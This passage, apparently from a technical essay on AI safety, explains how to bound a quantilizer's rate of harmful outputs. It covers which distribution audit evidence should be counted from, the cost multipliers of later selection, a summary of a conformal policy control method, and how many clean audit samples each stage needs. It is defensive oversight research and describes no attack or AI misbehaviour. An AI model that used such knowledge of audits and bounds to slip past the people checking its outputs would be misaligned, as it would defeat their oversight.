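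Mixed authorship also weakens the bound. If the harmful share is at most one in a million for human pages, but developers can show only that it is at most one in 10,000 for AI pages, the limit for the whole crawl is 0.76 × 0.000001 + 0.24 × 0.0001, or about 25 in a million. The limit on harmful outputs then rises from 0.48% to 12%, so the clean audit of filtered text, which gives a limit of 3%, becomes the better evidence.

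Developers could avoid much of this by using crawls from before 2022, when AI text was rare. Choosing pages by date is a hard filter on the full archive, but it wouldn't use up any safety margin. The evidence about people applies directly to the older pages, so the count can start after that filter.

### Counting from where the evidence was gathered

The same reasoning works for any stage. The count should start at whichever distribution the evidence describes. If E is that distribution and u is an upper limit on its expected hidden cost, then

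expected c under Q ≤ u × (largest value of Q(x) / E(x))

This rule resolves the extreme cases. If the strictest possible filter leaves one document, someone who has read it carefully has excellent evidence about it, and the search that found it no longer matters. Someone who hasn't read it and relies on the general harmlessness of human writing must count the full factor of ten billion. Nobody should start from random strings, because nobody has useful evidence about exactly how harmful they are.

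Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use a similar principle in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a safe policy, a way of choosing outputs that already has acceptable risk, and an untested optimized policy. They cap the optimized policy's probability for each output at β times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Raising β moves the system away from the safe policy and toward the optimized one.

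To choose β, they use outputs from the safe policy that have already been checked for harm. They weight each output by how much more likely it is under the capped policy, and add a worst-case allowance for the next, unseen output. They then raise β as long as the estimated risk stays within the user's limit. This can permit more change than a worst-case multiplier would, because the checked outputs show whether the optimized policy favors the harmful ones. After the first round, they calculate the weights relative to a mixture of the earlier policies, because the checked outputs come from several of them.

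Prinster and colleagues tested this with a small language model that proposed sequences of symbols. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the task. With a moderate cap, fewer did, and the best valid sequences were slightly better. Their guarantee holds on average over prompts, if the kinds of prompts don't change, and it includes an error term for how sensitive β is to any single piece of data. They write that the guarantee's strength "scales with how much is actually known about what is safe."

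An auditor could sample at several stages for a quantilizer on filtered text. The table shows how many documents or outputs the auditor would have to read, without finding any harmful ones, to be 95% confident that at most 1% of the quantilizer's outputs are harmful.

| Where the auditor samples | Later cost multiplier | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 4,760 | 1.4 million |
| English part of the crawl | 1,340 | 400,000 |
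| Filtered text | 100 | 30,000 |
| Trained model, without the quantilizer | 100 | 30,000 |
| Quantilizer's outputs | 1 | 300 |

An auditor can sample from the trained model with no more reading than sampling from the filtered text would take, and the model's samples are better evidence. A bound that starts from the filtered text needs an extra term for the model's errors, which samples from the model already include. The trained model is therefore a better starting point, even for someone who accepts the case for the filtered text. The auditor does need to use prompts like those of real users.

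Sampling the final outputs takes by far the least reading, but the auditor has to start again whenever the developer changes the score, because the quantilizer then selects different outputs. A clean sample from the model without the quantilizer covers every possible score, as long as q2 stays the same or increases, but the auditor needs a new sample when the developer retrains the model. Evidence about the raw text still applies after the filter, model or score changes, which is a good reason to collect it despite the large multiplier. For harms that auditors can't recognize by reading, a track record may be the only evidence available at any stage.

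Evidence can also cover one harm and not another. Cohen and colleagues, for example, assume only that the humans whose actions their imitator learns from avoid the particular bad outcomes in question, not that they are trustworthy in general. A bound on dangerous medical advice could therefore start from an audit of the model, while a bound on some slower harm starts from the raw text of a particular year.

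A figure such as "4.6 nats" or "at most 100 times" is incomplete unless it names the distribution it is measured from. A usable bound has to state the distribution that someone examined and its date, the harm they looked for, how they would have recognized it, and the resulting limit with its confidence level. It also has to give the largest factor by which all later selection can multiply that harm. If the count starts from raw text, this factor should be calculated from the local retained fraction for the prompts in question, since the corpus-wide fraction can give a factor that is too low.

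For the audit in the example, the statement might be that reviewers read 10,000 random documents from the filtered text and found none of the dangerous medical advice they were trained to recognize. With 95% confidence, the rate of such advice in the filtered text is below 3 in 10,000, and the quantilizer can multiply it by at most 100, to 3% of outputs. The statement also has to allow for the difference between the model and the filtered text. If the total variation distance between them is 0.001, the limit rises from 3% to 13%.
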